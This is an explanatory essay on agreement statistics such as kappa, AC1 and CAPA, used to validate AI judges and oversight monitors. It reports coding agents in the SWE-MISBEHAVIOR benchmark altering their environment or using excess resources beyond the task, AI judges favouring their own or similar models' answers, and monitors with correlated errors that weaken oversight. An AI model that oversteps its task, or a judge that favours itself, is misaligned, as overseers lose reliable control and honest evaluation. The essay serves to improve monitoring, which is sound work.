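Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (MethodsX) that AC1's chance term, 2m(1 − m), is the probability that two raters disagree if they label independently and each use plus at a rate of m. AC1 therefore subtracts the disagreement expected from unrelated ratings, whereas pi subtracts the expected agreement. For the table of 125, the expected disagreement is 0.0544 and the expected agreement is 0.9456.

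As a result, unrelated ratings can have a high AC1. Two raters who each independently label 90% of cases plus are expected to agree on 82% of cases and have an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as their totals allow. If two raters each label 10% of cases minus and never choose the same case, they agree on 80% of cases, with a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. In the table of 125, one rater gave two minus labels and the other gave five. They disagreed seven times, the most those totals permit, and AC1 is 0.941.

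Gwet's model assumes that raters guess as if flipping a fair coin, so frequent guessing would push the labels toward an even split. Under that assumption, labels that are 97% "plus" must reflect knowledge. The model therefore rules out a rater who writes "plus" on nearly everything without looking, but raters have a reason to do this when they know the other label is rare. Someone who labels an AI agent's runs and expects nearly all of them to be harmless could mark every doubtful run "harmless" and help produce a high AC1.

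In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a dataset of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Kappa was −0.011, PABAK was 0.808 and AC1 was 0.894. Shuffling the labels would have given an AC1 of about 0.895. The researchers published all these values and said that they "do not claim high chance-corrected agreement". They also kept only items that both raters had approved, so the choice of coefficient did not affect the dataset.

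Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet tested this claim by simulating raters who flipped a coin on 5% of cases, in a sample where 95% of cases were positive. Average kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and average AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated raters behaved as AC1 assumes raters do, and their true reliability was defined using the same assumptions. Vach and Gerke call it "in no way surprising" that AC1 came closer. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, although they find its comparison of observed agreement with expected disagreement counterintuitive.

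AC1 varies less than kappa from sample to sample. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.39 and AC1 about 0.06. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a 2022 simulation by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often had lower variance with several raters too. Lower variance is useful only if AC1 measures the right thing, since a coefficient that barely responds to the rare label will be stable even when the number of rare labels changes between samples.

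In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) tested stability more broadly by simulating eight raters who scored 100 cases on a nine-point scale. They fixed how closely the raters followed one another and varied the mix of cases. Fleiss's kappa, which extends pi to several raters, changed by 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the mix. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, changed by no more than 0.13. However, when the other raters ignored the first one, the kappa-type coefficients stayed closer to 0. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient ranged from −0.09 to 0.09. These random raters used all nine points equally often, so the simulation didn't cover the case that concerns Vach and Gerke, where ratings are unrelated but lopsided.

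The choice of coefficient also matters for real ratings. Quarfoot and Levine asked eight experts to rate 12 geometry problems on 14 traits. For one trait, how authentic the problems were, the coefficients ranged from 0.11 to 0.74.

### An experiment with real raters

In simulations, the programmer decides how raters guess. Zhao and colleagues instead studied how people guess. More than 300 people in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. Two of the bars were close in length and any others were much shorter, so people were nearly always choosing between the two long ones. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right.

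They varied three things:

- the number of categories, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8
- the difficulty, with the two long bars differing by between 8 pixels and 1 pixel
- the skew, with the correct answers split 50–50, 75–25 or 99–1

The researchers collected 9,950 pairs of ratings and resampled them to build four sessions of 100 pairs for each of the 96 combinations, 384 sessions in all. The sessions contain 38,400 pairs in total, so each collected pair appears about four times on average, and the sessions are not fully independent.

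Zhao and colleagues calculated the true chance agreement by doubling the number of times both raters chose the same wrong answer, because two people guessing between two bars should agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one. They subtracted this figure from observed agreement to get the "true reliability", which averaged 0.555. They then compared seven indices with it, including Perreault and Leigh's I_r, which is the square root of S when S is positive.

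| Index | Variance in true reliability explained | Mean value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.685 | 0.130 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.600 | 0.093 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.556 | 0.096 |
| I_r | 0.60 | 0.726 | 0.180 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.241 | 0.323 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Scott's pi | 0.31 | 0.237 | 0.327 |

Uncorrected agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, and the three most popular corrections were the worst. Skew explains much of their poor performance. When the split went from 50–50 to 99–1, mean kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55 to 0.56. AC1 rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

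None of the estimates of chance agreement tracked how much people guessed. True chance agreement rose from 2% on the easiest task to 38% on the hardest, while AC1's estimate rose only from 15% to 19% and kappa's fell from 63% to 51%. AC1's average value was close to the truth partly because its errors cancelled. It averaged 0.47 with two categories, where the true value was 0.54, and 0.66 with eight, where the true value was 0.58.

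### How far did the design decide the result?

The experiment's design explains much of the result. The raters had no information about the skew, so they had no reason to favour the more common answer when they guessed. In kappa's null model, raters label at random at their own overall rates, but the raters in this experiment had no way to guess like that. The design also meant that chance agreement could hardly depend on skew. Zhao and colleagues say that they chose it because it matches studies in which raters don't know what to expect, and they suggest a follow-up with raters who do. The follow-up would be closer to most labelling of AI behaviour, where people usually know that bad cases are rare.

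The definition of true reliability also favoured raw agreement, making it almost certain that percent agreement would predict it well. Suppose that people guess evenly between two bars. If both raters guess on the same cases, the true reliability defined above equals 2p_o − 1, which is S for two categories. If they guess independently and equally often, it equals √(2p_o − 1), which is I_r for two categories. In both cases, it rises with observed agreement and depends on nothing else. At the average agreement of 68.5%, the two formulas give 0.37 and 0.61, and the measured average of 0.555 falls between them.

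Defining chance agreement differently would have changed the target. Zhao and colleagues' method counts an agreement as chance only when both raters guessed. Gwet also counts agreements where one rater knew the answer and the other guessed it. Under Gwet's model, chance agreement equals the rate of disagreement, so it would have averaged 31.5% in this experiment, compared with 13% by Zhao and colleagues' method.

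The paper's "true reliability" is also on a different scale from the corrected indices, because it is a share of all cases, whereas the usual formula divides by 1 − p_e. An index that estimated the 13% chance agreement perfectly would give (0.685 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or 0.64, while the true reliability is 0.555. The paper says that such an index would underestimate reliability, but by its own formula the index would overestimate it. In at least one session the true reliability was −0.20, which is impossible for a share of cases. Sampling error or a shared misjudgement of the bars must have produced more wrong agreements than random guessing would.

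The experiment is still good evidence that kappa's chance term doesn't measure how often people guess, but it is weaker evidence that kappa is wrong at high skew. The average agreement figures imply that a rater was right about 78% of the time. If an answer is correct in 1% of cases, a rater with that accuracy will be wrong about 97% of the times they choose it, so a kappa of 0.04 is a fair description of those labels.

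### Why the verbal scales don't transfer

Landis and Koch wrote their scale, which calls values above 0.80 "almost perfect", for kappa. The cut-offs may be arbitrary, but the scale has a fixed reference point, because a kappa of 0 means that the ratings are unrelated. AC1 has no fixed value for unrelated ratings. The table below shows its value for two raters whose labels are unrelated and who use the common label at the same rate.

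| Share of cases given the common label | Agreement | AC1 | Landis and Koch's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | slight |
| 70% | 58% | 0.28 | fair |
| 80% | 68% | 0.53 | moderate |
| 90% | 82% | 0.78 | substantial |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.90 | almost perfect |

Researchers have nevertheless used the scale for AC1 for years. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, used it in a study of personality disorders. Two raters assessed 19 patients for antisocial personality disorder. They agreed that 16 did not have it and one did, and disagreed about the other two. Kappa was 0.44, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.87, or "almost perfect". If each rater had diagnosed the disorder just as often but their ratings had been unrelated, AC1 would have been about 0.77, which is "substantial" on the scale.

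Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, and they call it "whitewashing" to urge researchers to switch coefficients but keep the scale's labels. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also call applying the scale to AC1 inappropriate. The practice continues. *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a study of X-ray images, states that kappa's thresholds can serve as a guideline for AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* is more careful, noting that AC1 has no thresholds of its own yet and reporting kappa beside it.

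Gwet has proposed a benchmarking method that allows for sampling error, and *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* used it with the Landis and Koch scale. The method assigns the level of agreement that the data support with 95% confidence, so a small study may get a lower level. Unrelated ratings in a large, lopsided sample would still be labelled "almost perfect", because the method doesn't correct for the score that unrelated ratings would get.

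AI benchmarks have the same problem. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), which tests how well models locate events in videos, reports that a second annotator agreed with 91% of its quality-control decisions. AC1 was 0.879, which the paper describes as "substantial to near-perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Most of the decisions were "acceptable", so a high AC1 alone says little. But publishing observed agreement as well makes it possible to recover pi, provided there were two raters and two labels:

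AC1's chance term = (p_o − AC1) / (1 − AC1)

pi = 1 − (1 − p_o) / AC1's chance term

If the decisions had only two possible outcomes, AC1's chance term was about 0.26 and pi was about 0.65. Because the published agreement figure is rounded, pi could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.71. The annotators therefore agreed well beyond chance, although annotators deciding independently at the same rates would have had an AC1 of about 0.66.

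## How should agreement between AI judges and people be reported?

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by having people label a sample of cases and counting how often the judge gives the same label. They should publish the full table of counts, because neither raw agreement nor any corrected score alone shows whether the judge catches the rare cases it is meant to find. Studies from 2026 show how much readers can miss without it.

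### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. For each item, the judge decides which of two responses is better. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with an objectively correct answer, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is the accepted choice. For every judge, they reported both kappa and raw agreement with the reference labels, which they call exact match. Kappa was lower than exact match by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a gap they call "kappa deflation".

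Rearranging the formula for kappa shows what this gap consists of:

p_o − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

With two equally common labels, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, and the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement equals the judge's error rate. The gap is 5 points for a judge with 95% agreement and 20 points for one with 80%. Under the formula, the gap depends on both the judge and the benchmark, although Norman and colleagues write that it depends only on the benchmark. On JudgeBench alone, it ranged from 8 to 38 points.

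Norman and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, where exact match is 85%. Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. They attribute it to three balanced labels (first response better, second better, tie), which would put chance agreement at about one third, but kappa would then be 0.78. The likely reason for the lower kappa is that exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, agreement on all the comparisons was only about 65%, and ties account for about 20 of the 37 points between the two scores.

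JudgeBench has a similar mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges that are both right on more than 95% of the same items must use the labels at nearly the same rates, so their chance agreement must be nearly equal. The published figures imply chance agreement of 0.77 for Gemini and 0.65 for Claude, which can't both be true of the same items. Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if researchers calculate them from the same cases.

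Skewed labels can also be blamed for a low kappa that ordinary disagreement would explain. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Thirteen reported the judge's raw agreement with experts, with a median of 0.83, and ten reported kappa, with a median of 0.78. The lowest kappa was 0.59, in a study with 0.80 agreement, and Li, Li and colleagues say this can happen when one category dominates. But these two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which is roughly what two equally common labels would produce. With such labels, a judge that disagrees with experts on one case in five gets a kappa of about 0.6. If there were more than two labels, the most common might have covered about 70% of cases, which is still not extreme.

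In another reviewed study, the agreement rate depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. The judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one of several experts is easy even by chance. If three experts each chose between two labels by flipping a coin, a judge would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

### The judge that always answers "no violation"

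Suppose people label 1,000 agent runs and find violations in 20 of them, or 2%. A program that always answers "no violation" matches their labels on 98% of the runs. The table compares this program with two hypothetical judges that do read the runs.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no violation" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 |
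| Cautious judge | 5 of 20 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Alert judge | 16 of 20 | 49 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Agreement, PABAK and AC1 all rank the alert judge last, below a program that ignores the runs. Of the four measures, only kappa penalises the program for this, with a score of 0.

However, kappa gives the same score to a judge that misses 15 violations and one that misses four. Which is better depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. If the violations are attempts to switch off a security log, most developers would gladly read 49 harmless runs to catch 11 more of them. To choose between judges, developers need to see both the false alarms and the sensitivity, which is 0%, 25% and 80% for the three judges.

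### When is "paradox" a fair explanation?

The alert judge's kappa is low mainly because violations are rare, so "paradox" is a fair explanation. But people can use the same explanation to excuse a judge that misses the cases that matter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a difficult case. This benchmark tests whether coding agents do things that the task didn't call for, and AI judges decide four of its 11 measures. To validate the judges, Do and colleagues had three annotators label 200 runs and compared each judge with the annotators' majority vote. Each cell below gives raw agreement, then kappa.

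| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files, or too few | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Not following the instruction | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Altering the computing environment | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

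After reading the judges' reasoning, Do and colleagues concluded that the negative kappa scores come largely from the prevalence paradox. They explain that violations of the last two kinds were so rare that a few disagreements about them pushed kappa below zero.

If the agreement figures and the kappas come from the same 200 labels, we can work out the counts behind them. Only one set of counts fits for the computing environment. People flagged one run, which all three judges missed, and Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek flagged 14, 3 and 51 other runs. For excessive resources, people flagged three runs. Gemini and Claude caught none, and DeepSeek caught two while raising 103 false alarms.

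These counts support only part of the explanation. Missing the only violation in a sample is very weak evidence about sensitivity, since the 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 1 runs from 0% to 97.5%. But the rarity of violations doesn't explain the false alarms. On one measure, DeepSeek flagged a quarter of the runs that people considered harmless, and on the other it flagged half. Do and colleagues also found that most disagreements involved very long logs, and they suggest that the judges lose track of what has happened, which would be a weakness in the judges rather than in kappa.

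Prevalence explains even less in the first two rows. For file reading, Claude and DeepSeek have kappas near 0, but Gemini has a kappa of 0.85 on the same runs, with the same base rate. Gemini's figures imply that giving every run the more common label would have produced about 86% agreement with people, slightly more than the 85% that Claude and DeepSeek achieved. On instruction following, every judge disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the runs, so a handful of rare cases can't explain the low kappas.

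Different instructions may account for some of the disagreement between judges and people. Do and colleagues told annotators to label a run harmless if it was unclear whether the agent had used excessive resources, but they didn't include this rule in the judges' prompt.

In the benchmark's published results, which use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, one agent altered its environment unnecessarily in 53% of system tasks. In the validation sample, none of the judge's 14 alarms on that measure matched a human label, so the validation provides no evidence that people would agree with the 53% figure.

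*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses three AI judges to confirm failures that an automated attacker provokes in a weak model. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of cases, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. There were no human labels, so these figures measure consistency between judges, not accuracy. Khandelwal attributes the high agreement mostly to the base rate and recommends also publishing disagreement by category. The judges never disagreed on reasoning tasks but disagreed on a third of the instruction-following tasks, so developers can use the breakdown to decide which categories to examine.

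Khandelwal's case selection also matters. The published kappas fit 30 cases, not the stated 45, with seven "pass" votes, each on a different case. There is one case per task, and every task ended in a confirmed failure, so the sample seems to leave out attempts that all three judges passed. Such a sample gives judges little chance to show that they agree on passes, so the low kappas are not evidence against them. But nobody has tested whether the judges would pass a good response.

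Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied what happens when developers tell judges to ignore citation-style formatting. Two annotators checked the test pairs, and the paper reports their agreement using PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa, because kappa "is known to collapse" when labels are skewed. The annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs meant to be equivalent, and they labelled 183 of those 184 "equivalent". PABAK was 0.84 and AC1 was 0.92, while kappa would have been between about 0.07 and 0.10.

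Omitting it does little harm here, because the count of 183 out of 200 already supports the claim that most of the pairs are equivalent. The two coefficients add little, and they assume different numbers of labels. The AC1 value matches a calculation with the four labels that annotators could choose from, but the PABAK value matches one with two labels. With four labels, PABAK would have been 0.89.

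Leaving out kappa hid a good result for the paper's main finding, which depends on 100 other pairs in which one response was moderately better. The annotators agreed on all 100, preferring the same response in 91 and giving a different label to the other nine, so kappa would have been 1.

The same paper reports more detail about its judges. People called nine of those 100 pairs ties. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared 42 ties, about 12% of which matched a human tie. These figures imply that the judge found five of the nine human ties and declared 37 others, which gives a kappa of 0.06. This much disagreement explains the low kappa without any paradox.

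A low kappa can fairly be called a paradox when the sample contains enough rare cases and the judge catches most of them with few false alarms. If the sample has too few rare cases to tell how well the judge detects them, switching to a coefficient that gives a higher value doesn't resolve the uncertainty. If the judge misses most of the rare cases, or flags harmless cases about as often as rare ones, the low kappa is warranted.

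### Why enriching a test set changes kappa

When violations are rare, a random sample contains few of them. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 violations, and at a base rate of 2%, people would have to label about 3,000 runs to find that many. Researchers therefore often add known or suspected violations to the test set.

Enrichment changes kappa even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Let p be the share of violations, q the share of cases that the judge flags, and J the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Then

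kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The alert judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so J is 0.75. The rows below differ only in their mix of cases.

| Share of violations | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.03 | 0.95 |

A developer who tested this judge on a balanced set could truthfully report a kappa of 0.75, but kappa would be 0.36 in ordinary use, where 2% of runs contain violations. AC1 would instead be lower on the balanced set than in ordinary use, making the balanced test look harder.

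RewardBench shows how much the mix of labels can affect kappa. Its standard loading code puts the accepted response first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A". Norman and colleagues explain that kappa is then 0 for every judge, because there is no second label to distinguish from the first. When they randomised the order, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on the mix, so researchers can measure them on an enriched set and use the formula to estimate kappa at the base rate expected in use. This works only if the violations and harmless cases in the set resemble those the judge will evaluate in use. Blatant violations written for the test would make sensitivity look too high.

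Using the judge's flags to choose which cases people check causes a less obvious error. Suppose the alert judge reads 10,000 runs, 200 of which contain violations. It flags 650 runs, including 160 of the violations, and misses the other 40. People then check all 650 flagged runs and a random 650 of the 9,350 unflagged ones, and can expect to find about three of the missed violations. Sensitivity calculated from the checked runs is 160 out of 163, or 98%, but the judge's true sensitivity is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

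Counting each unflagged run about 14 times corrects the estimate, because each one represents about 14 runs. The three missed violations then count as about 40, and the estimate returns to 80%. The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on how many violations happened to be among those 650 runs.

### What to publish

For the alert judge, a useful report would take only a few lines:

> Two people independently labelled 1,000 runs, chosen at random from one month's use, then settled their disagreements. They found 20 violations. The judge caught 16 of them (sensitivity 80%, 95% interval 56% to 94%) and missed 4. It flagged 49 of the 980 other runs and cleared 931 (specificity 95%, 95% interval 93% to 96%). Kappa between the judge and the settled labels was 0.36. The table below compares the two people's original labels.

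The four counts let readers calculate any coefficient they prefer. The intervals show that the judge might miss between 6% and 44% of violations, which readers couldn't tell from a figure such as "95% agreement on 1,000 runs". The number of rare cases limits what the study can show, no matter how many harmless runs people label.

Agreement between people gives readers something to compare the judge with. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) assessed how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses, and their kappa was 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a shared set of labels. Three AI judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against those labels. These figures aren't quite comparable with the 0.80,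 which measures agreement before the discussion, because discussion may have removed some individual mistakes from the shared labels. Comparing each judge with each person's original labels would be fairer.

The figure for agreement between people has to come from the same cases as the figure for the AI judge, because kappa depends on the mix of cases. Not every case needs two human labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts independently labelled the same 20 Italian court judgments and divided another 30 between them. The researchers could then compare the experts with each other using the same measures they used to compare the model with the experts.

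When a judge answers several questions, each question needs its own agreement table. Suppose two raters each answer "yes" to one question 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and that their answers to each question are unrelated. Kappa is 0 for each question, but pooling the answers gives 0.64 because both raters say "yes" more often to the first question. Reese and colleagues report agreement for each question as well as overall. Their 448 answers come from only 64 responses to 16 user messages, so a confidence interval that treated the answers as independent would probably be too narrow.

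Norman and colleagues recommend further checks for judges that compare two responses, including swapping the order of the responses and repeating the test at least three times. Repetition alone isn't enough, because a judge can consistently favor one position regardless of which response is better. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, but its choices between the two positions were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

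## How much agreement between two AI models is more than chance?

Two models agree more than chance when they agree more often than two models with the same accuracies would if they made their mistakes independently. This baseline is easy to calculate, but it depends on what "independently" means when some cases are harder than others.

### What a second overseer adds

Suppose one monitor misses 10% of misbehaving runs and another misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.5% of those runs. If the weaker monitor misses everything that the better one misses, both will miss 5%, and the weaker monitor adds no protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same error rates for two models that check claims, and give the general formula:

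joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Raw agreement doesn't measure how much two models' errors overlap, because it also depends on how accurate the models are. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models that are each 50% accurate agree on only 50% of cases when their errors are also independent.

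### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare how people and neural networks recognise images. It ignores which answer each one gave and records only whether the answer was right:

c_obs = share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

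The accuracies are a₁ and a₂. The result is Cohen's kappa with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels.

Suppose two monitors are each 90% accurate on 1,000 runs, so each makes 100 mistakes, and 40 of those mistakes are on the same runs. Both monitors are right on 840 runs and both are wrong on 40, so they agree on 88% of runs. If their mistakes were independent, they would be expected to agree on 82% of runs and share only 10 mistakes, a quarter of the number they actually share. Error consistency is the six-point difference in agreement divided by the largest difference possible, which is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

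Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks on three sets of altered images. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three sets.

Error consistency is a noisy measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals by resampling the cases, and concludes that the gap between humans and machines is probably real but that the measure often can't distinguish one model from another. High accuracy makes the noise worse. Two monitors that are each right on 99% of 1,000 cases make ten mistakes each, and if they share one mistake rather than none, their error consistency rises from −0.01 to 0.09.

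### From error consistency to CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of error consistency on multiple-choice questions because it counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers and ignores how confident the models are. The paper proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) instead.

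Observed agreement is how often the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over the questions.

The null baseline comes from accuracy. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Goel and colleagues define an independent model as one that gives this same probability to the correct option on every question and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If a question has k options, two such models agree with probability

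c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA then applies the usual correction for chance.

Their worked example has two questions with options A and B. A is correct for the first question and B for the second.

| | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (A is correct) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 (B is correct) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

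Observed agreement is 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models' top choice is right on the first question and wrong on the second.

Even identical models can have a low CAPA. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, two copies of it have a CAPA of 0, because observed and chance agreement are both 0.52. With two options, CAPA is positive only if the models tend to do better on the same questions.

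Goel and colleagues reject a null based on how often each model chooses each letter, because the order of the options is arbitrary and "A" on one question is unrelated to "A" on the next. Such a null also counts agreement as more than chance when it arises only because both models know the answers. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, with independent errors and the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. They choose the same letter on 81.3% of questions. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the letters, is 0.75 because it sets chance agreement at 25%. The accuracy-based null sets chance agreement at 81.3%, so the corrected score is 0.

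They also keep the two accuracies separate, whereas Scott's pi averages them. If models with accuracies of 20% and 80% are both right or both wrong on half the questions, their corrected score is 0.26. Two models that are each 50% accurate would score 0 with the same agreement. This is kappa's second paradox, but it makes sense here because we would expect models with such different accuracies to agree less.

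The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly is harder to defend, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose that on every four-option question, one tempting option attracts three quarters of the wrong answers. Two models that err independently would then match on 59% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly.

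### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They chose questions that also make sense without the options, and each model answered them in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, and the share marked right was the model's score.

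The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84 across the judges. Accuracy accounts for part of this, since better models should score higher and also tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. All nine remained statistically significant, although the 95% interval for the lowest ran from 0.03 to 0.60.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

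The control for accuracy is imperfect because the judges marked free-form answers and the control used multiple-choice ones. Goel and colleagues report that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well on the free-form version. Five of the nine judges come from those two families, so part of the judges' apparent favouritism may be accurate marking.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related bias when they used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This pattern can arise without favoritism, because a judge will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake, and will mark a correct response as wrong if it doesn't know the answer.

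Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a null baseline for the narrower claim that judges prefer their own answers. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and measured how likely it was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

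This baseline holds the question fixed, so difficulty can't explain any remaining difference. However, it can hide favouritism towards similar models. If another model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge may vote for both answers for the same reason, leaving a difference of zero. The correction also doesn't make the judge's votes more accurate, so anyone relying on Llama 4 Scout's verdicts still needs to know about the 35.3%.

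### Similarity in training, and the trend with capability

Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger "student" model learns from labels produced by a smaller "supervisor". They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' average of 79.2%.

Students improved more on tasks where they had initially been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy between supervisor and student. Most of the original correlation therefore reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was to begin with.

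The researchers also trained each student on correct labels, which gave more direct evidence that students learned things only their supervisors had learned. On test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. When the supervisor was also wrong, the student it trained was right only about 12% of the time. That 12% is a useful null baseline, because simply retraining on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of predictions.

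Their most worrying finding is that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two sets of multiple-choice results:

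| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Match when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of more accurate models matched more often in both sets and in a third set of 20 models that rated job applicants. This supports the trend, although the Hugging Face answers come from the same leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used.

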